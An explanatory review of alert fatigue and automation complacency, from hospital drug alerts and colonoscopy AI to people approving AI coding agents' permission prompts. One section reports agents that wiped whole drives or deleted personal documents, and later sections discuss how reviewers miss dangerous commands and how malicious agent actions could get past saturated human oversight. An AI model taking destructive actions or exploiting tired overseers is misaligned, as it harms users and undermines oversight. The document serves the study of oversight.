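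A clinician's activity when an alert appears can matter more than the time of day. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* found that prescribers in an English hospital were more likely to override alerts about the risk of blood clots during ward rounds than at other times. The study observed only 119 alerts, but its finding is consistent with *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support*, in which clinicians said they were much less likely to accept suggestions when they were behind schedule.

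The junior doctors in Newton and colleagues' study reported more alert fatigue late at night and at the end of a shift, which they attributed to workload. They also reported more at the start of a shift, when they did not yet know enough about their patients to respond properly. One said that being emotionally drained could lead to more dismissals, so tiredness may add to the other causes. Twenty interviews can't show how much tiredness contributes, and the doctors described how they felt, not how many alerts they overrode.

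### A definition that researchers could test

Researchers can't tell whether alert fatigue has increased or decreased until they agree on how to measure it. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for doctors, and only one gave an operational definition, meaning a way to decide whether alert fatigue is present. That review measured fatigue by the number of alerts, which assumes that more alerts always cause more fatigue.

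The other reviews mostly reported how many alerts appeared and how often doctors accepted or overrode them. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences. Accepting a useful alert and overriding a useless one would both count as appropriate. A doctor who has learned which alerts to ignore would therefore not count as fatigued, even with a very high override rate.

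Their definition would be hard to apply in a hospital that has used alerts for years. The clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study already accepted less than 1% of drug alerts. If some had stopped reading them long before the baseline, their response rate would not fall further, and the definition would miss the problem. Starting the baseline when a new alert is introduced would help, but not if doctors already distrust alerts in general.

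Researchers should also report responses to real and false alerts separately, because a doctor who overrides all 1,080 alerts in the earlier example would score 92% for appropriate responses.

Computer records can also miss appropriate responses. *The Use of a Decision Support System in Swedish Pharmacies* reports that pharmacists often dealt with a problem but left the alert open, because they lacked time to close it or wanted colleagues to see it. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as examining the records, since a doctor can find an alert useful and still dismiss it quickly.

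### Removing and redesigning alerts

The obvious remedy is to remove useless alerts. Ancker and colleagues describe a children's hospital that did this for drug interactions, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour, though they may have taken the remaining alerts more seriously. Suppose they accept 7 alerts in every 100. If the hospital removes 50 that they would have overridden anyway, they still accept 7, but out of 50, so the override rate falls to 86%.

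The same problem can make a redesign look like a failure. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* examined an advisory before and after its format changed. Clinicians clicked the advisory's link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, but the advisory appeared 1.12 times per patient before the change and 4.92 times after it, so clicks per alert fell by more than three quarters.

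Removing alerts also has a downside if some of them were real. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the false alerts in the earlier example but also 10% of the real ones.

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| After filtering | 81 | 198 | 29% |

If doctors heeded half of the 90 real alerts before, they caught 45 problems. With only 81 real alerts left, they must heed more than 55% of them to catch more problems than before. A trial that reports only a drop in alerts or overrides can't show whether doctors caught more problems. Ray and colleagues warn that making alerts more selective could cause dangerous omissions, and may not help if fatigue didn't cause the overrides. In that case, explaining the danger more clearly might work better.

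Another option is to rank alerts by severity and interrupt doctors only for the serious ones. The hospital in Cincinnati already hid some low-risk warnings from most prescribers, though it still showed all of them to pharmacists as a precaution. Clinicians seem to accept the principle of ranking by severity. One interviewed for the study of hospital alerts said false alarms are tolerable when the danger is serious.

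*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that staff responded much more to interruptive alerts about smoking than to passive ones. Postponing an interruptive alert did not save staff time, partly because it came back later. The researchers suggest lengthening the delay or limiting the alert to two or three appearances per visit.

Statistical models can reduce interruptions by selecting the patients who most need attention. In a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University from August 2022 to February 2023, a suicide risk model determined when doctors were prompted to screen a patient. The interruptive prompts increased screening more than tenfold, according to *Interruptive alerts boost suicide risk screenings by over 10x, study finds* (The Educated Patient, 2025). The trial is good evidence that doctors will respond to a well-targeted interruption, but half a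 year may be too short to show whether they keep responding.

More accurate alerts could also create the opposite problem. Newton and colleagues point out that if AI-based alerts are nearly always right, doctors may start to accept them automatically. A busy doctor would then be less likely to miss a real warning but more likely to follow a wrong one. Monitoring reliable software less closely is a different problem from alert fatigue, but both could happen because people adjust their attention to how often checking has been useful.

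## Reliance on automated advice over a session

A doctor whose software has been right all morning may stop checking it. Because this can happen within a single session, it can look like fatigue, but the cause is the software's run of correct advice.

The term "automation complacency" comes from aviation, where NASA used it in its coding manual for incident reports to describe inattention based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". A pharmacist who approves a vial without looking at the photograph, because the program has made no mistakes all day, is complacent. In automation bias, the pharmacist looks at the photograph, sees a pill of the wrong colour and still approves the vial because the program predicts a match.

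Complacency and automation bias overlap. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) points out that people may follow wrong advice because they skipped the check or because they discounted what it showed. Skipping the check is much the same as complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both problems affect experts as well as beginners. It also finds that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

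A well-rested reviewer can also be complacent. One way to distinguish complacency from fatigue is to see what restores careful checking. Rest should help a tired reviewer, but it gives a complacent one no new reason to doubt the software. Finding a mistake in the software's advice should make a complacent reviewer more careful at once, even in the last hour of a shift. A developer who approves an AI agent's fiftieth harmless command without reading it may also be complacent rather than tired.

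### Steady and changeable automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on complacency. Forty people used a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel and supervised a program that monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The program fixed most malfunctions, and people had to catch the ones it missed.

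*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants, all adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. In the constant group, the program always caught 14 of the 16 for half the participants and 9 of the 16 for the other half. In the variable group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

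The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later ten-minute block, the variable group caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the program missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The 1993 paper reports that the gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

The researchers switched the program off without warning for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the variable group.

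Tiredness can't easily explain these results. Both groups worked for the same length of time on the same tasks, and the variable group kept its high detection rate. The constant group improved in the last two blocks, when it had been working longest. Its members may have improved because they noticed that the program had failed, or because they had many more malfunctions to respond to.

The effect appeared only when people had competing tasks. In the study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who only monitored the gauges detected malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the program was. A pharmacist who answers the phone while checking vials is therefore more at risk of complacency than one who only checks vials.

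### Is it wrong to monitor a reliable system less?

A person can monitor a system as much as they should and still miss a malfunction. People doing three tasks at once have to divide their attention, and under the checking rule described earlier, they should give less of it to a system that rarely fails.

It may be sensible to check a program less often when it misses fewer malfunctions, and to accept some misses. In the flight simulation, a malfunction that nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every ten seconds could therefore catch every malfunction, but someone who glanced every 30 seconds would catch only about a third. Glancing every ten seconds takes 60 glances per block. That is 30 glances for each malfunction caught if the program misses two in a block, and about nine if it misses seven.

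Researchers therefore need to know how much monitoring would have been best before they can call anyone complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model that calculates this for a similar simulation. Under the model's assumed costs, the best monitoring strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently but became more efficient over time. The paper concludes that this pattern does not fit complacency.

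The 1992 results are evidence against the view that people were economising sensibly. If they were, those whose program missed seven malfunctions per block should have watched more closely than those whose program missed two, but there was no significant difference between them. Watching less should also have freed attention for the other tasks, but the constant group, which missed more malfunctions than the variable group, was no better at tracking or managing fuel.

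This reply is good but not conclusive, because the groups were small enough to hide moderate differences. The researchers had also told everyone to concentrate on the other two tasks, so participants neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. The groups received the same instructions, so this can't explain the gap between them, but it does make the low detection rate a poor guide to how professionals behave when checking is their main job.

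### Checking a computer's diagnoses

The experiments by Manzey and colleagues are closer to the work of reviewing recommendations. In the first, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to identify the cause and order a repair while doing two small side tasks. A computer aid suggested a diagnosis to 42 of them, who could check it by opening the relevant gauges and graphs. The other 14 had no aid.

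The students worked through five blocks and had the aid in the middle three. During those three, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify the diagnosis. They had mostly learned to check more efficiently, although they skipped more of the necessary steps when a fault was complicated to verify.

The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until the last one in its final block. Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid (43%) accepted its wrong diagnosis of that fault, while 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the fault correctly.

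Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Before a reading contradicted the aid, they had spent as long on each reading as the students who caught the error. When one did, only the students who caught the error slowed down. A record that a reviewer opened the right image or document is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer examined it.

The aid was wrong only once, so the experiment can't show whether people became more likely to accept wrong advice as time passed. The one clear change over time, the drop in optional checks, happened while all the advice was right.

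Manzey and colleagues also found, in a second experiment, that a failure by the aid affected people more strongly than a run of correct advice. In earlier studies they cite, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. Trust may therefore build slowly during a shift and drop suddenly when the reviewer catches an error. If so, checking would not necessarily decline steadily over the shift.

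### Reliance after a night without sleep

The same laboratory tested whether sleepy people rely more on the aid. Thirty-two engineering students used the simulation once during the day and once between 4am and 8am, after more than 20 hours awake. Each session had five blocks of 40 minutes. The students checked more when they were sleepy, although the researchers had thought they might check less to save effort.

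| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who accepted the one wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Sleepiness therefore reduced reliance on both right and wrong advice. The last row comes from only 32 decisions, one per student, but chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time.

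The students seem to have compensated for their sleepiness, since they reported more effort at night and responded more slowly on one of the side tasks. Compensating may be possible for one night in a laboratory, with about six faults in 40 minutes, but harder for someone who works nights every week or has hundreds of cases to check. Tiredness may also be easier to overlook on an ordinary afternoon than at 4am, when there is an obvious reason to be careful.

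On average, the amount of checking did not change significantly across the three blocks with the aid, by day or by night. But the seven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis during the day had checked less and less as the session went on. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, they opened only 61.5% of the necessary readings, while the nine who rejected it opened all of them. An employer who looks only at a team's average could miss the reviewers who most need help.

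### Professionals and longer sessions

Experiments with professionals vary the AI's quality more often than the person's tiredness, as the heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues did. People can learn to resist advice that has become worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers lowered the AI's quality, then partly recovered, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. In the paper's test with a professional dermatology task, which did not measure fatigue, misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9%. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which measured neither time nor fatigue, found that tutors were wrong in 66% of cases where the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for members of the public.

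Very few studies of reliance cover a whole shift. The flight simulation lasted two hours, split into four sessions, and each session of the sleep experiment lasted less than four hours. Performance might decline during longer watches without breaks for other reasons. For example, people in a simulated car that mostly drove itself noticed fewer hazards as a 40-minute drive went on. They had no recommendations to judge, so this looks more like the vigilance decrement than growing trust in advice.

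### How software can offset a human decline

Automation may also protect people from the effects of tiredness. In the sleep experiment, students with the most automated aid, which also carried out the repair steps, found faults as quickly at night as by day. But once they had to work without it again, they did much worse at night than by day. An aid can therefore hide tiredness until it stops working. Gaube and colleagues use the term "handover" for this kind of oversight, in which a person takes over because an AI system has failed or reached its limits.

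Whether software offsets fatigue depends on what the person has to find. Some software can catch things the person misses, such as a program that marks suspicious spots while a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. With other software, the person's job is to catch the program's mistakes, and the program can't help with that.

When software adds detections, the share of targets that the two find together is:

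joint detection = p + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share the person finds alone, and r is the share of the person's misses that the software recovers. Suppose tiredness lowers p from 80% to 60%, and that r is 70%.

| | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Person searching alone | 80% | 60% |
| Person searching with software that adds detections | 94% | 88% |
| Person catching the software's errors | 80% | 60% |

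Suppose fatigue lowers a reviewer's detection rate from 80% to 60%. When the software's detections add to the reviewer's, the combined rate might fall by only 6 percentage points. When the reviewer has to catch the software's errors, the rate falls by the full 20 points, so if 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a rested reviewer misses four errors and a tired one misses eight.

The protection also depends on the doctor responding to the software's marks. If a tired doctor starts ignoring them, so that r falls to 20%, joint detection drops to 68%. The doctor still finds more with the software than without it, but detection declines by 26 points over the day, a larger decline than for a doctor working alone. Automation complacency could cause a similar drop if the doctor searches less carefully and relies on the software to find what they miss.

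### Colonoscopy later in the day

Colonoscopy offers the best field evidence on whether AI offsets a decline in performance over the day. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps while slowly withdrawing it. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Quality is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

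*Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed two randomised trials covering 1,780 colonoscopies at a hospital in Wuhan, China. It compared colonoscopies from the early part of each half-day (8am to 11am and 1pm to 3pm) with those from the late part (11am to 1pm and 3pm to 5pm).

Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 13.7% early in the session to 5.7% late, while with AI it was 23.0% early and 22.1% late. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that the odds ratio for early versus late detection was about 2.5 times as large without AI as with it (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0).

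However, the AI group combined different kinds of software. One program marked possible polyps on the screen. Another monitored the camera's withdrawal and warned the endoscopist about moving too fast or slipping past part of the bowel. Some patients had both.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Marking polyps only | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Monitoring the withdrawal only | 19.5% | 20.0% |
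| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

When the software only marked polyps, detection still fell by more than ten points. Lu and colleagues report that this fall was not statistically significant (P = 0.08), but it is too large to dismiss in a group of 268 patients, and there is no good evidence that it was smaller than the fall without AI. Detection held steady only in the groups where software monitored the withdrawal. This monitoring is the reverse of reviewing automated recommendations, because the program checks the doctor's work.

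The trials randomly assigned patients to AI or no AI, so they provide good evidence that the software helped late in each half-day. The evidence that fatigue caused the decline in adenoma detection without AI is weaker, because the trials did not randomize the time of day, and 64% of early patients came for screening, compared with 56% of late ones. The researchers adjusted for this and other differences but did not measure tiredness. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because only 15 patients in the late group without AI had an adenoma detected.

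A smaller study seems to offer weak support for the idea that marking polyps is enough. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on the Adenoma Detection Rate throughout the Day* (2023) covers 303 colonoscopies by the same endoscopists with and without a polyp detection system. Detection declined significantly during the day without AI (P = 0.015) but not with it (P = 0.65). Yet the overall detection rate was no higher with AI (39%) than without it (43%). A significant decline in one small group but not in another is also weak evidence that the two groups differ.

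A larger Montreal study found the opposite pattern. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies by their position in the endoscopist's day.

| | Procedures 1 to 3 | Procedures 4 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| With AI | 49.9% | 39.9% |

Endoscopists found more adenomas with AI early in the day, but the advantage had disappeared by the fourth procedure. Huang and colleagues suggest alert fatigue as the cause. The endoscopists may instead have become complacent, searching less carefully because they trusted the software. The published results don't include how endoscopists responded to individual marks from the software, so they can't distinguish between these explanations or establish whether endoscopists ignored correct marks, incorrect ones or both.

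The Montreal pattern could also be partly chance. Detection with AI fell by 10 points while detection without it rose by 1.5, a difference of 11.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from just below zero to about 24 points.

The Montreal and Wuhan results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, detection fell by about ten points among endoscopists using software that only marked polyps. The results differ mainly for endoscopists working without AI. Their detection rate fell by more than half in Wuhan but did not fall in Montreal, so there was no decline for software to offset there.

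Findings also differ on whether human performance declines over the day. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* reports no fall in detection, even in evening sessions, and notes that earlier studies conflict. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis* reports higher adenoma detection with AI in the morning and afternoon, but the increases were not significant and only two endoscopists took part.

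The evidence that detection software helps overall is stronger. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a cluster-randomised study that compared whole facilities across more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted the software and fell slightly at the others. Analysing those records by time of day could give far more precise results than any of the studies above.

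Changing the schedule may work as well as adding software. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which detection stayed steady when endoscopists worked three-hour shifts, had 45 minutes for each colonoscopy or saw six patients in four hours. They note that many busy hospitals could not adopt such schedules.

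## Repeated approval of AI agents' actions

An AI coding agent takes actions itself and asks the user's permission for some of them, whereas software that marks polyps leaves the next step to the doctor. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and a language model works on it by reading files, changing them and running commands on the user's computer. One session can involve hundreds of these actions. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

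### How an agent asks for permission

When an action needs permission, the agent stops and shows a prompt. The user can usually allow the action once, allow it and skip similar prompts in future, or refuse. After a refusal, the agent often looks for another way to do the task.

Companies differ in which actions their agents must ask users to approve. Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor change files inside the user's project without asking. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second model checks the riskier actions and blocks those that seem dangerous.

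*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line, which can be hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result, but not how the file would change. Short commands can be just as unclear. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

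### Approval fatigue and alert fatigue

Approval fatigue means granting permission carelessly after many requests. As with alert fatigue, the easiest response is the one that lets the work continue. Doctors continue by overriding an alert, while users of AI agents continue by approving the agent's action. Alert fatigue therefore leads people to override automated recommendations more often, and approval fatigue leads them to do so less often.

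A drug alert appears when a rule detects a possible problem, but an agent may ask permission for every command of a certain type, including harmless ones. These permission prompts are harder to ignore than the alerts at the hospital in Seoul, because the agent waits for an answer.

### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93%. The increase could mean that users have become less careful, that the agent has improved, or that different people are now answering the prompts.

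Anthropic suggests that many users approve actions by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task. But a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a single command does, so even careful users can be expected to reject plans more often than commands.

The 97% also excludes every action that users have chosen not to be asked about. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

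Experienced users of Claude Code use automatic approval more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (periods from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the increase in interruptions small.

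The interruptions are weak evidence of careful supervision. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Perhaps few of these involved a dangerous action. An interruption may also come too late to prevent damage, because the agent has already started. The people who reached 750 sessions may have been unusually trusting from the start, so the figures may partly reflect who kept using the agent.

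Automatic review greatly reduces the number of approval requests. Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatic mode interrupt the user at least once.

### Fatigue or well-founded trust?

A high approval rate, like a high override rate, can occur even when reviewers check very carefully. If 30 of 1,000 prompts deserve refusal, a reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%, the same rate as a reviewer who refuses 30 at random and catches almost none of the prompts that deserved refusal.

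Quick approval can also be a sensible use of time. Suppose one command in 10,000 would destroy eight hours of work, and careful reading catches 70% of such commands. By the checking rule described earlier, reading a prompt then saves an average of about two seconds (0.0001 × 28,800 seconds × 0.7), so anyone who takes longer than that to read it loses time overall. If the same command could destroy 1,000 hours of work, reading would save an average of about four minutes per prompt. Quick approval could therefore be reasonable on a hobby project but reckless on a company's main database.

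### Why people say yes

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about their permission decisions and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default.

The participants gave several reasons for checking more or less closely:

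- Stakes mattered most. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.
- Time pressure made people check less. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and reading nothing.
- Confidence grew with success. About 32% said they supervised an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times.
- Habit also played a part. About 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee stopped caring because the requests were so similar.

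*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reasons from 12 regular users of generative AI, who also checked less when a task did not interest them. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Most of these reasons don't require tiredness. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees did call it exhausting to pay attention to each request before answering it, but that person was still doing so.

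Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver rather than a real preference. They therefore advise against software that treats repeated clicks on "allow" as permission to approve similar actions in future. The advice is sound even if fatigue contributes little, because someone rushing to meet a deadline has not expressed a lasting preference either.

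People may also overestimate how carefully they read. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample is too small to show that the larger survey's 48% is wrong, but both figures are self-reported.

### Reports of damaged files

To find out what happens when supervision fails, Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. Some agents had wiped whole drives or deleted personal documents. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved lost data or other losses that nobody could fully recover.

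User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports involved both.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to decision fatigue and approval fatigue, citing earlier literature, but did not measure either. Fatigue from the prompts doesn't explain why someone would turn them off on the first day, and a person who approved an incomprehensible command may have been fully alert. The reports also can't show how often approval goes wrong, because they leave out the many sessions in which nothing happened and any damage that nobody noticed.

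### Reviewing code that AI has written

Even if nobody checks an agent's individual commands, a colleague may check the finished code. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which another programmer can comment on, approve or send back before it becomes part of the shared code. AI has greatly increased the number of pull requests.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled and AI was writing about 90% of pull requests.

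The company had three times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only one and a half times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. Human review became less common and less detailed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

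Among pull requests that a person reviewed at all, the share without any written comment rose from about 56% to about 69%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for detailed review and more pull requests to cover, which could explain the rise without approval fatigue. A silent approval can also follow a careful reading, so the figures don't prove that reviewers stopped reading the code carefully.

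The share of pull requests that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but reverts can miss a lot:

- A stable share can hide a growing number. With three times as many pull requests, the same share means three times as many reverted changes.
- Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI.
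- Nobody reverts a fault that nobody has found, and fewer people were reading the code.
- Code can work correctly but be hard to understand or change later.

More reassuringly, the researchers also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. But they did not know which files each change affected, so they could not link particular fixes to particular faults.

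Detailed review has declined well beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Growing trust in AI may not fully explain the decline, since comments also fell sharply on pull requests without traceable AI use, although some of those may have contained AI-written code that the researchers could not identify. Longer changes could also have lowered the number of comments per line.

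*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) comes closer to measuring habituation, because it followed 400 individual reviewers through 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests. Between the first and last tenth of their experience, the reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of humans' pull requests fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

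The study attributes this to habituation under a growing workload, and notes that the typical pull request did not get smaller. But size is weak evidence of quality. Reviewers and their colleagues may have learned which tasks to give to agents, which should also raise approval. Reviewers averaged only 29 reviews each, so some may also have been learning how to judge an agent's work. Nobody checked whether the later approvals were more often mistaken, so the study can't distinguish habituation from justified trust.

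### What happens within a session

Most of this evidence does not measure changes within a session. He and colleagues compared months, *Habituation at the Gate* compared stages of a reviewer's experience, and Anthropic compared rates of automatic approval and interruption between accounts with different numbers of sessions. Salerno and colleagues relied on participants' memories, and Zhong and colleagues assumed that fatigue had occurred. Only an Anthropic experiment, the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, and an informal browser game measured performance at different points in a session, and none of them followed professionals through a working day.

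For its experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

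This is the most direct evidence that people check an agent's actions less carefully as approvals accumulate. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the research company randomized when that command appeared, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest from the start. Those testers may also have become complacent, rather than tired, after so many harmless prompts.

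The low catch rate at the start matters more than the decline. Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so using fresh reviewers would not have solved the problem. Users may catch more in real work, where a mistake could destroy their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publicise the result, since it was promoting auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

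Dissanayake and colleagues found the opposite trend. In their experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six programming tasks with an AI agent, in two rounds of three. One task in each round contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%).

Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, and several said this made them more suspicious. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they were better at recognising the defect. The feedback, practice or both may have outweighed any tiredness. Users who approve permission prompts rarely get such feedback, because they may not find out that a command was harmful until much later, if at all.

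The experiment also suggests that caution can fade quickly, even without a long period of work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Players of the browser game approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs, or about ten per run. Players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then more towards the end. Ten decisions are too few to tire most people, so the later misses may have come from rushing as time ran out. About a third of the commands were threats, so players had far more reason to be suspicious than someone using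 an agent at work.

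## The argument that scrutiny of AI advice falls across a work shift

Some recent papers on AI oversight assume that people check less carefully the longer they supervise a system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) put this most strongly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a tired overseer may approve an agent's plan quickly because the explanation reads fluently, and they recommend enforced breaks because they consider fatigue inevitable. Much of their paper is about slower changes, such as losing skills through lack of practice, so only part of it applies to a single shift.

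Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares two filters that decide which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. One sends the reviewer five actions a day, the other 500. Turan argues that by the 300th harmless request the reviewer is used to clicking "Approve", so a malicious action is more likely to get past someone who reviews 500 actions than someone who reviews five. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also warns that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene.

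None of these authors measured how many errors people catch at different points in a shift. Turan calls the existence of fatigue obvious and simulates it with a formula:

reliability = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity)]

A simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan acknowledges that the shape of this curve is an assumption and proposes a study to fit it to real people.

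The argument has four premises:

1. Hours of review make checking more effortful, or make people less able to do it.
2. Reviewers then drift towards the easiest response.
3. With AI advice, the easiest response is to accept.
4. Reviewers therefore miss errors that they would have caught earlier in the shift.

### Does checking become harder?

Long mental work seems to make further effort less attractive, as Wiehler and colleagues found in a day-long experiment. The evidence that it reduces ability is weaker, because experiments on radiologists after a day's work have had conflicting results.

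People can also feel worse without performing worse. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) asked airport security officers to inspect simulated X-ray images of cabin baggage for an hour. Officers who worked without a break reported more distress than those who rested for 10 minutes after every 20, but performance did not fall in either group.

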